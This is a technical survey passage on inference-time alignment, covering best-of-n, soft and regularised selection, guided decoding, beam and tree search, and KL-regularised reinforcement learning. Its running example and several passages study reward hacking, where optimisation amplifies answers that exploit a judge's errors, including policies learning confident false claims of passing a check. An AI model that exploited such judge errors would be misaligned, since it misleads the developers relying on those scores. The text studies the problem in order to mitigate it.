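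Even with the best n, the guaranteed regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a regret proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly. They also find that when answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible.

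Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that squared error is the wrong way to measure a judge used to pick the best of n answers. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer wins. In the running example, the judge's mean squared error is 0.075, and 0.072 of this comes from giving ordinary wrong answers 0.3 instead of 0, which does no harm because correct answers still score higher. The exploit causes all the harm at large n but contributes only 0.001 to the error.

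They instead measure how often the judge ranks two of the starting policy's answers differently from their true quality, counting a tie in only one of the rankings as half a disagreement. In the running example this pairwise error is 0.0012. Their bound includes a term that grows roughly as n times the pairwise error, which is about 0.03 at n = 24 and above 1 at n = 1,000. The actual chances of returning the exploit are 2.4% and 63%, so the pairwise error is a reasonable indicator of the risk.

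Sriraman and Block prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the judge is measured by pairwise error and the goal is win rate on true quality. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which Block also worked on, because the two papers measure success differently. In the cases where best-of-n did badly, a few rare answers greatly affected average quality, but such answers barely affect win rate. Win rate suits chat and fiction, where people can compare answers but have no natural scale for them. It is a poor guide when some answers are dangerous, because a slightly clumsy answer and a disastrous one each count as one loss.

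None of these formulas gives an exact n, because they leave out constants and depend on errors that the developer cannot see, so it is easier to find n by experiment. The developer takes prompts for which a checker or human readers can measure true quality, draws a large pool of answers to each, and simulates different values of n by sampling from the pool. Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers per prompt for their experiments. The best n on average may still be too large for some prompts, because the starting policy's success rate and the judge's errors vary from prompt to prompt.

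### Changing the selection rule

Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as probable as it was under the starting policy, so with enough samples it returns even very rare exploits. Several newer selection rules limit how much a high score can raise an answer's probability, which lets the developer draw more samples without selecting more aggressively.

The simplest method, from Sriraman and Block, draws n answers and returns a random one from the top 1/k by score. However large n is, no answer can become more than about k times as probable as it was before selection, so an exploit with a probability of 0.1% can rise to at most about k × 0.1%. As n grows in the running example, the chance of a correct answer with k = 5 approaches 99.5%, better than the 97.2% peak of best-of-n, but with k = 1,000 the method returns almost only exploits. The developer still has to choose k well, so Sriraman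 and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a decline at large n is not a concern.

**Soft best-of-n** picks one of the n candidates at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance. It returns candidate i with probability proportional to exp(s · scoreᵢ). With s = 0, all candidates are equally likely, which is the same as using the starting policy. As s grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the running example, as n grows, the chance of a correct answer settles at about 98% with s = 12 but below 1% with s = 100.

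Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, tested this rule on prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, and a language model served as the gold judge. They first converted each judge's scores to percentiles, as their theory requires. With a weak judge, best-of-n's choices became less harmless at large n, and soft selection reduced this decline. But improving the judge mattered far more than softening the selection. Harmlessness scores ranged only from roughly 0.48 to 0.52 with the weak judge, while they rose from about 0.50 to 0.85 with a stronger one.

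**Regularised selection**, which Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

w = max(0, (score − c)/β).

The program sets the cutoff c so that the weights average 1 over the n samples. It then goes through a set of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The weight rises linearly with the score, so an answer that scores slightly higher than another gains only a slight advantage. In the running example, the rule returns a correct answer 99.4% of the time when β = 0.12 and n is large, but a very small β brings the exploit back.

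This rule maximises the average score minus β times the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the starting policy. That divergence averages the square of how far π(y)/π₀(y) is from 1, so it grows quickly when a rare answer becomes many times more probable. KL divergence grows much more slowly then and does less to discourage exploits. With the right β, the rule achieves the best possible regret in Huang and colleagues' setting. For any fixed β, its guarantee holds however large n becomes.

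The measured gains were largest with the weakest judge. The table lists the judges in order of size and gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting policy, Phi-3-Mini. Accuracy was measured on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and the margins of error are about one point.

| Judge | Best-of-n, n = 8,192 | Regularised selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
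| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

On harder mathematics and on science questions, most differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new rule, because the researchers picked its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in these experiments, in either accuracy or the number of samples needed. In practice, regularised selection is therefore useful mainly as protection against a badly chosen n.

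**Pessimism about unfamiliar answers** lowers the least trustworthy scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers from the starting policy. The network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires only prompts, not human labels.

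In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B wrote up to 512 answers per problem and OASST was the judge. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, but also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Judge alone | Penalty alone | Judge and penalty |
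|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak, which regularised selection had struggled to do. On the other two tests, ignoring the judge and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better than using the judge's scores, with or without adjustment.

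On one GSM8K problem, the judge ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it lacked the final line that the prompt asked for. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the gain may come from favouring answers in the required format, which a developer could check with a few lines of code.

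The penalty's effectiveness depended on the size of the network predicting the features and on which model's features it predicted. A larger network predicted the reward model's features more accurately but was worse at selecting answers, apparently because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Predicting a randomly initialised network's features worked much less well than predicting the reward model's.

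The penalty is based on the assumption that unfamiliar answers are more likely to be exploits than correct answers. It works well in the running example because correct answers are common and the exploit outscores them by only 0.1, so a small extra penalty on the exploit is enough. If the starting policy almost never finds the solution to a problem, the correct answer would look unfamiliar too, and the penalty could prevent it from being picked.

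### Training a judge or imitating good answers

A developer with a labelling budget but no judge can either collect good answers and fine-tune the starting policy to imitate them, or score the starting policy's own answers, train a judge on the scores, and use best-of-n. In an experiment on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) found that best-of-n overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew. To work out when this should happen, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare the two options mathematically on a simple task in which every answer is a string of T bits.

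In their setup, an unknown rule produces the correct string one bit at a time, each bit depending on the prompt and the earlier bits. The learner has a fixed set of candidate rules. Fine-tuning picks the candidate that best predicts each next bit in m example answers. Best-of-n picks the candidate whose implied scores best match the scores of m answers from the starting policy, then uses that candidate as the judge. Each score is 1 or 0 and depends on either the whole string or only its last bit, much as a maths grader may check only the final number.

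Fine-tuning does better than best-of-n when the candidates include the true rule and the examples follow it exactly. Its error then shrinks in proportion to log(T)/m, where T is the answer length in bits. If the score covers only the last bit, the error of best-of-n can shrink as slowly as T/m, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000-bit answers, T is about 145 times log(T). The gap arises because an example answer shows the correct bit at every position, while a score on the last bit gives very little information about how to reach it. If the score covers the whole string, the error of best-of-n also grows only with log(T).

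Best-of-n can beat fine-tuning when the candidate rules don't include the true one. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which one candidate always gets the last bit right, but fine-tuning picks another that always gets it wrong, even with unlimited examples. This can happen because fine-tuning gives every bit equal weight, although only the last one counts. It also trains each prediction on the correct earlier bits, but in use the model continues from its own, which may be wrong. Best-of-n learns directly from the score that matters, and with enough data its accuracy depends on how closely the best available judge matches the true scores.

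Best-of-n can also outperform fine-tuning when the candidate rules include the true one but the example answers do not follow it exactly, for instance because they contain noise. Both methods eventually become accurate, but in the worst case fine-tuning needs a number of examples proportional to T, while best-of-n does not.

The cases against fine-tuning show only what can happen. Somerstep and colleagues expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-n as models become able to represent more rules, especially for long answers. Their guarantees for best-of-n require the starting policy to have at least a probability α of a correct answer on each prompt. When the candidates include the true rule, the error bound is proportional to −1/ln(1 − α), so it is about 220 times larger for a policy that is right 0.1% of the time than for one that is right 20% of the time. A developer with the weaker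 policy would do better to collect example answers first.

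## Letting the judge steer an answer as it is written

Best-of-n finishes every answer before the judge scores any of them, so a solution that goes wrong in its second line takes as much computation as a good one. This is especially wasteful when the starting policy is rarely right. Guided search can save much of this computation by abandoning weak answers early.

### Predicting how an unfinished answer will turn out

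A judge that steers has to estimate how good an answer will be once the policy has finished it. Researchers call a function that does this a value function. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, it is

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = the average of r(x, y) over the ways the starting policy might finish the answer,

where r is the judge's score for a finished answer.

In the running example, the value before the first word is 0.42, the starting policy's average score. Suppose one opening step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and to an ordinary wrong answer otherwise. Its value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. A much rarer opening leads to the exploit 60% of the time and never to a correct answer. Its value is 0.72, so the program would favor it over the first. Even a perfect value function predicts the judge's score rather than true quality, so steering does not remove the judge's errors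 on finished answers.

Most reward models are poor value functions because they are trained only on finished answers. *GenARM* (2024), a paper on guided generation, notes that their scores for partial text are inaccurate. The program could instead complete the answer from each candidate token and score the result, but this takes a lot of computation. With 20 candidates for each token, a 500-token answer would need 10,000 completions, or about 2.5 million extra tokens.

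An option that needs less compute is to train a separate model, called a prefix scorer, to predict the final score from a partial answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of doing this. The first samples answers from the starting policy, scores each finished answer, and trains the model to predict that score from every point in the answer. Many answers share the same opening, so the prediction that minimises the squared error is their average score, which is the value. The second trains the model's predictions to satisfy a property of the value, which is that it equals the average value one token later, weighted by the starting policy's probabilities. The judge's score sets the value of a finished answer.

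On held-out pairs of finished answers, the prefix scorers picked the answer people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training scores.

Process reward models already score partial answers, but only those that predict whether the final answer will be correct, like Math-Shepherd, are value functions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a judge on a public set of human labels and found that even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected that the labelled solutions, which GPT-4 had written, differed too much from those of their PaLM 2 policy, so they switched to a judge trained on that policy's completions.

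A developer may also have a value model left over from training. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains one alongside the policy, and *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reuses it to guide generation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, notes that PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of the answer.

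### Reweighting one token at a time

The finest-grained form of steering changes the probability of each next token. Mudgal and colleagues call their version controlled decoding. For each candidate token z, the program multiplies the frozen model's probability by a factor that grows with the value of the answer so far plus z:

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) · exp(λ · V(answer so far, z)).

Suppose the frozen model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their values are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. With λ = 5, the new probabilities are 19%, 72% and 9%. With λ = 0, the probabilities don't change, and a larger λ favors high-value tokens more strongly. The formula gives the best trade-off between value and KL divergence for each token, assuming the frozen model will write the rest.

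The amount of computation depends on how the judge reads the candidates. With 20 candidates per token, a judge that rereads the whole text for each one would process about 2.5 million tokens over a 500-token answer. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) stores the judge's earlier computations, so the judge processes only the new token for each candidate, or 10,000 tokens in all. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes designs that score all the candidates in one pass, which cuts the total to 500.

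Controlled decoding can also work in blocks. The frozen model writes K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. This takes about as much compute as best-of-K, but the user can start reading after the first block.

Mudgal and colleagues first used answer length as the reward, so the final score contained no judging errors. Choosing among six continuations per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. On helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger model as evaluator, token-by-token steering barely helped. Steering by block helped substantially but did not match best-of-n, and the same was true for summaries. Quality is harder to predict from a partial answer than length, which probably explains much of the difference from the length results. Longer blocks did better than shorter ones, up to the 32-token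 maximum they tested.

Steering can match best-of-n with a large n while sampling only a few candidates per block, because its choices accumulate. Picking the best of six adds at most 0.96 nats of KL divergence per block, so a ten-block answer can end up as much as 9.6 nats from the starting policy. Best-of-n would need about 40,000 samples to move that far. For the same reason, a small guided search can find exploits that best-of-n would find only with a very large n.

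### Beam search over reasoning steps

For mathematics, the natural unit to score is a reasoning step, often a line or paragraph. A beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. In each round, the policy writes several continuations of each, a process reward model scores them all, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones. When the solutions are complete, the judge selects the final answer.

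One example problem is to find the probability that two dice show at least one six, which is 11/36. The search has kept two partial solutions. Solution A begins "Each die shows a six with probability 1/6", and solution B begins "First find the chance of no sixes". The policy writes three continuations of each.

| Continuation | Judge's score | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Add the chances, 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 0.81 | 4% |
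| A2: So 12 of the 36 outcomes contain a six | 0.74 | 2% |
| A3: Multiply the chances, 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36 | 0.31 | 1% |
| B1: Each die avoids a six with probability 5/6, so both do with probability 25/36 | 0.69 | 95% |
| B2: Both show a six with probability 1/36, so neither does with probability 35/36 | 0.40 | 1% |
| B3: Add the chances of avoiding a six, 5/6 + 5/6 | 0.12 | 1% |

A1 and A2 survive, but both count a double six twice. All six continuations in the next round therefore build on that mistake, and the search will probably return 1/3. The judge scored B1 too low, which put it third, and the search cannot return to it later.

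Best-of-6 would have finished all six solutions. B1 needs only one more line, 1 − 25/36 = 11/36, and a judge that gave it a middling score halfway through might well give the finished version the top score. Both methods generate roughly the same amount of text, but the beam search calls the judge six times per step, while best-of-6 calls it six times in total.

One remedy is to run several small beam searches independently, so that partial solutions in one search don't compete with those in another. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes this method, called diverse verifier tree search. In the dice example, it would keep the best continuation of A and the best continuation of B, so B1 would survive. The paper cites earlier work in which the method beat ordinary beam search on easy and medium problems when the budget was large.

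Another option is to score less often. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats scoring frequency as a setting that should depend on the budget, the problem's difficulty and the judge's accuracy on single steps. On three sets of mathematics problems, it reports consistent gains over best-of-n and fixed-frequency scoring.

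### Guided search against best-of-n in mathematics

Snell and colleagues compared the methods at equal budgets of up to 256 generated answers, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. With small budgets, beam search did significantly better than best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and beam search often ended up doing worse than best-of-n.

The average combines different results on easy and hard problems. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels by how often the policy solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the third and fourth it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. On the easy problems, the search seems to have exploited the judge, since the policy already solved many of them and harder optimisation mostly amplified the judge's errors. Some of the search's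 solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, while others were only one or two steps long.

Snell and colleagues also tried looking ahead, with the policy writing up to k further steps before the judge scored each candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it takes k + 1 times as much compute, and it generally did worse than the other methods given the same compute. Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the samples, such as 16 instead of 64. That comparison leaves out the compute for estimating difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

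The case for search was weaker with a newer policy and judge. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search, a method described below, 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the two searches generated considerably more text than best-of-8.

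At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so the judge often failed to pick a correct answer from among them. It was even worse at judging early steps, as its score's correlation with final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search depends on those early scores, which best-of-n can work without.

Other work favours search. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), tree search did best as the generation budget grew, followed by beam search and then best-of-n, although best-of-n did best when time was short. This is nearly the reverse of Snell and colleagues' result, in which beam search was strongest at small budgets. The studies used different policies and judges, and search would keep improving for longer with a judge that scored steps more reliably. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*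 (2026) presents a newer judge that slightly outperformed Qwen's process reward model at picking finished answers, with less step-level training data.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, work out how many candidates a judge can handle. They assume that one candidate is correct, that its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that the judge adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The best of many wrong candidates then gets a lucky bonus, which catches up with Δ when the number of candidates reaches about

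n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

The limit is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise and about 91 if it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the judge allows a much wider search. Beyond the limit, a wrong candidate will usually outscore the correct one. This does not by itself make search worse than a single sample, as the paper suggests, because when only one candidate in n is correct, a single sample would seldom be correct either.

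The experiments show how much the judge matters. They used beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with up to 16 candidates per step. The models gained 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over a single sample when Math-Shepherd guided the search. When the models' own confidence in the text guided it instead, one model stayed level and the others lost 3.9 and 5.4 points. The comparison does not include best-of-n, which might have gained as much with the same computation.

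### Tree search and board games

Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search can return to a partial answer it passed over earlier, because it keeps the whole tree of options and repeatedly chooses where to look next. The best-known versions play board games using a network with two outputs, a policy that gives each move a probability and a value function that predicts the result of the game.

To choose a move, the program starts at the current position and follows the most promising branch until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move on the path. After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, it normally plays the move it has visited most often. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a typical rule for choosing a branch. The program takes the move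 a with the highest

Q(a) + 1.5 · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, P(a) the policy's probability for the move, N(a) the number of visits to it, and N the number of visits to the position. Suppose that after 16 visits, one move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and 14 visits, while another has Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and 2 visits. Their totals are 0.74 and 1.05, so the program looks at the second move next. A single bad evaluation therefore does less damage than in a beam search, because the program can come back and average in more evidence.

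In games, adding search makes a trained network much stronger. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The ratings in the AlphaZero and Leela rows come from one tournament, and the others are on separate scales.

| Program | Policy alone | Value function alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, 5 seconds per move | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
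| AlphaZero, chess, 400 evaluations | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess, 400 evaluations | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Braun's program, chess, 100,000 searches | 1,658 | – | 3,251 |

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero's network without search was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it was stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo.

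In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela. When each program used only its value function, it scored the position after each legal move and played the move with the best score, which amounts to using the judge directly as a policy. Both programs played better this way than with their policy output, and better still with search.

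The gains from search diminish. Braun's program gained about 800 points from its first 100 searches per move, but only 137 when searches increased from 10,000 to 100,000. The searching player in these comparisons also uses far more computation per move, so the results don't show that search beats other uses of the same computation. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that in the game Hex, a developer can trade computation in training against computation during play at a predictable rate.

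Networks can learn much of what search finds. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on 15 billion position evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish. Without search, it reached a rating of 2,299 in their tournament, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the evaluations reached 2,711. The network's rating against people in online blitz games was 2,895, which led to claims of grandmaster strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think such claims go too far, because nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the strongest network of this kind for play without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. The top engines still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April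 2026.

Board games suit search unusually well. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, the rules determine what each one does, and a finished game has an undisputed result. Braun's program learned its value function from 3.25 million of its own completed games. A reasoning step, by contrast, can be almost any sentence, and the judge has usually been trained on far less evidence about where such sentences lead.

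### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search while developing R1, and dropped both. According to the R1 report, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. The report also says that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra work. Tree search failed partly because the value model that guides it was hard to train, so the policy could not keep improving through search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, dates both attempts to its early stages.

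DeepSeek instead trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with exact checks for the reasoning tasks. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model without this training, solved 39.2%. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes the trained model checking its steps, backtracking and trying other approaches within a single answer, so the policy had learned to do part of what a search does without a judge steering it. The model wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

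Later results support part of DeepSeek's account. Cinquin and colleagues' judge gave unreliable scores for intermediate steps, which is the weakness DeepSeek's report describes. *TreeRL* (2025) also notes that a fixed process reward model is open to reward hacking as training goes on. But it found that sampling answers as a tree during reinforcement learning improved the trained policy, and *DeepSearch* (2025) also got better results by building tree search into training on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's failure therefore does not show that tree search is useless for language models. The strongest evidence against tree search concerns using a separately trained judge to steer a finished policy.

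### When steering pays

To compare best-of-8 with guided search, suppose a solution has ten steps and one wrong step ruins it. Best-of-8 writes eight full solutions, and we assume the judge picks a correct one if there is one. Guided search writes eight candidates for each step and keeps one, so it generates the same amount of text. Here we assume that if any candidate is correct, the judge keeps a correct one 95% of the time.

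| Chance that the policy gets a step right | One unaided answer | Best-of-8 | Guided search, 95% reliable judge | Guided search, perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 58% | 96% |
| 80% | 11% | 60% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 97% | 60% | over 99.9% |

When the policy rarely completes a solution unaided, steering it works far better, even with an imperfect judge. When the policy often succeeds unaided, steering does more harm than good, because a judge that is right 95% of the time gets ten decisions in a row right only 60% of the time. Both effects grow with the length of the answer. Over twenty steps, a policy that gets each step right half the time would almost never finish a correct solution unaided, but the same judge would get every decision right only 36% of the time.

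He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of the advantage in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. Error guarantees for best-of-n can worsen exponentially with answer length, while the main search term in their guarantee for beam search worsens only polynomially. Their method steers by the policy's own probabilities and uses the judge only on finished answers, so it needs the strong assumption that the correct partial answer is always more probable than any other of the same length. They show that without this assumption, a search that keeps one partial answer can lose the correct one at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. The losses that Dalal and colleagues measured when models steered by their own confidence suggest that the assumption often fails in practice.

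Steering also requires the judge's scores to be informative before the answer is finished. Losing a queen changes the value of a chess position immediately, but the quality of a mystery story may depend on an ending that the policy has not yet written. A developer can test the judge on partial answers before building a search. The starting policy completes each of a few hundred partial answers, say, 16 times, and an exact checker or gold judge measures how often the completions succeed. The developer then takes pairs of partial answers at several distances from the end and checks how often the judge prefers the one with the higher success rate. If the judge is reliable only in the last few steps, the search should use long blocks or score only finished answers, as best-of-n does.

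## Training a policy on the judge's scores

Reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores to change the policy's weights, so the trained policy can answer in a single attempt, without the judge. With best-of-n and guided search, the program has to search again for every new answer.

### One training update

A training run repeats the same four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch. In the running example, a group of eight might contain two correct answers and six ordinary wrong ones.
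2. The judge scores them. The correct answers get 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average is 0.45.
3. The program turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. The simplest method subtracts the group's average, which gives each correct answer +0.45 and each wrong answer −0.15.
4. The optimiser changes the weights so as to increase the sum of advantage × ln π(answer). Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others less likely.

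The common algorithms differ mainly in the last two steps. RLOO compares each answer's score with the average score of the others in its group. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. PPO trains a value model to predict the expected score and limits how far one update can move the policy.

The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. In the running example, about 17% of groups of eight contain only ordinary wrong answers. If the policy were right once in 10,000 tries, more than 99.9% of groups would contain no correct answer. Like best-of-n, training therefore depends on the starting policy sometimes succeeding, although training on easier prompts can make success on harder ones more common.

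### The objective and its optimum

Developers usually want a high score without too much change to the policy. The standard objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over answers y that the policy π writes, r is the judge's score and π₀ is the starting policy. The coefficient β is the price of divergence: with β = 0.1, moving one nat further away is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 0.1.

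To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z.

If we put this into the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The policy π affects only the last term. KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same argument to show this. π* multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, as in Sharma and colleagues' bandit problem.

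The DPO loss also comes from the rearranged formula. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's probabilities.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The paper also explains that without the penalty (β = 0), the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Even with a perfect judge, a policy for writing stories would end up with one story per prompt.

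### The running example under training

The optimum for the running example depends heavily on β.

| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Judge's average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20.0% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 31.3% | 68.6% | 0.2% | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 64.6% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 1.54 |
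| 0.02 | 57.4% | 0.0% | 42.6% | 0.94 | 3.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 1.00 | 6.81 |

The share of correct answers peaks at 98.1%, when β is about 0.083. As β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the policy goes from excellent to almost always giving the exploit, while the judge's average score keeps rising. The right β also depends on the judge's scale. If every score were ten times larger, β would have to be ten times larger to give the same policy.

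At its best, training does about as well as best-of-n. Best-of-24 is right 97.2% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.59 nats, and the optimum for β = 0.1 is right 97.7% of the time at 1.54 nats. The two methods also fail in the same way. Once the only wrong answers left are exploits, the judge's average score is 0.9 plus 0.1 times the fraction of answers that are exploits. With either method, an average of 0.95 therefore means that half the answers are exploits.

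### Getting the same policy without training

The formula for π* contains no weights, so a program can sample from π* using only the starting policy and the judge. Soft best-of-n does this approximately, and approaches π* as n grows if s = 1/β. If the highest possible score is known, a program can sample exactly by drawing an answer from the starting policy, accepting it with probability exp((score − highest score)/β), and trying again after a rejection.

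In the running example, this takes about 13 draws per accepted answer when β = 0.1, 426 when β = 0.02 and 991 when β = 0.01. A policy trained to the optimum would need only one draw. In principle, then, training creates no behaviour that search could not find. It does the search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

This equivalence is useful when a developer can't change the weights, as with commercial models available only through an API. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, run several copies of such an agent in parallel. After each step t, they update a copy's importance weight, which estimates how much more likely its history would be under π* than under the original agent:

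new weight = old weight × exp(V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) + r(sₜ₋₁)/β).

Here s is the state of the task, r is the reward, and V is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. At chosen points, the program replaces the copies with a random sample of them, in which copies with large weights tend to appear several times and copies with small weights tend to drop out. With enough copies, the final weighted set approximates samples from π*.

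The tests covered online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. The method beat prompting and, with enough computation at test time, also beat training with GRPO. But these results only partly test the theory. To pick a single result, the method can keep the run with the highest total reward, which is closer to best-of-n than to a random draw from π*. The rewards also came from the environments, so the agents had no judge of answer quality to exploit.

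### Where real training departs from the formula

Training runs rarely reach π*, and many no longer aim for it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. In the original work on language models, a controller instead adjusted β to keep the policy near a target divergence, raising β by a limited amount when the policy had moved further than the target and lowering it when the policy had moved less.

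With little or no penalty, the formula predicts a policy that gives almost nothing but the exploit, but training may stop long before that. If a policy has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer, the gradient for each number at the start equals the answer's probability times its advantage. That is 0.2 × 0.48 for a correct answer and 0.001 × 0.58 for the exploit, so the gradient for correct answers is about 165 times larger. A developer who stops early could therefore get a good policy even if the optimal policy for the chosen β is terrible.

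The judge's errors do more harm when training a language model than with this simple policy, because the model uses the same weights for all its answers. If confident claims of having passed a check raise the score on thousands of prompts, training on each prompt makes the model more likely to make such claims on all the others. Because the weights are shared, the model may also be unable to represent π*.

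Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and approximating the target badly, two failures that need different remedies. When β = 0.01 in the running example, the target itself is bad, so a better optimiser would make the policy worse.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's comparison
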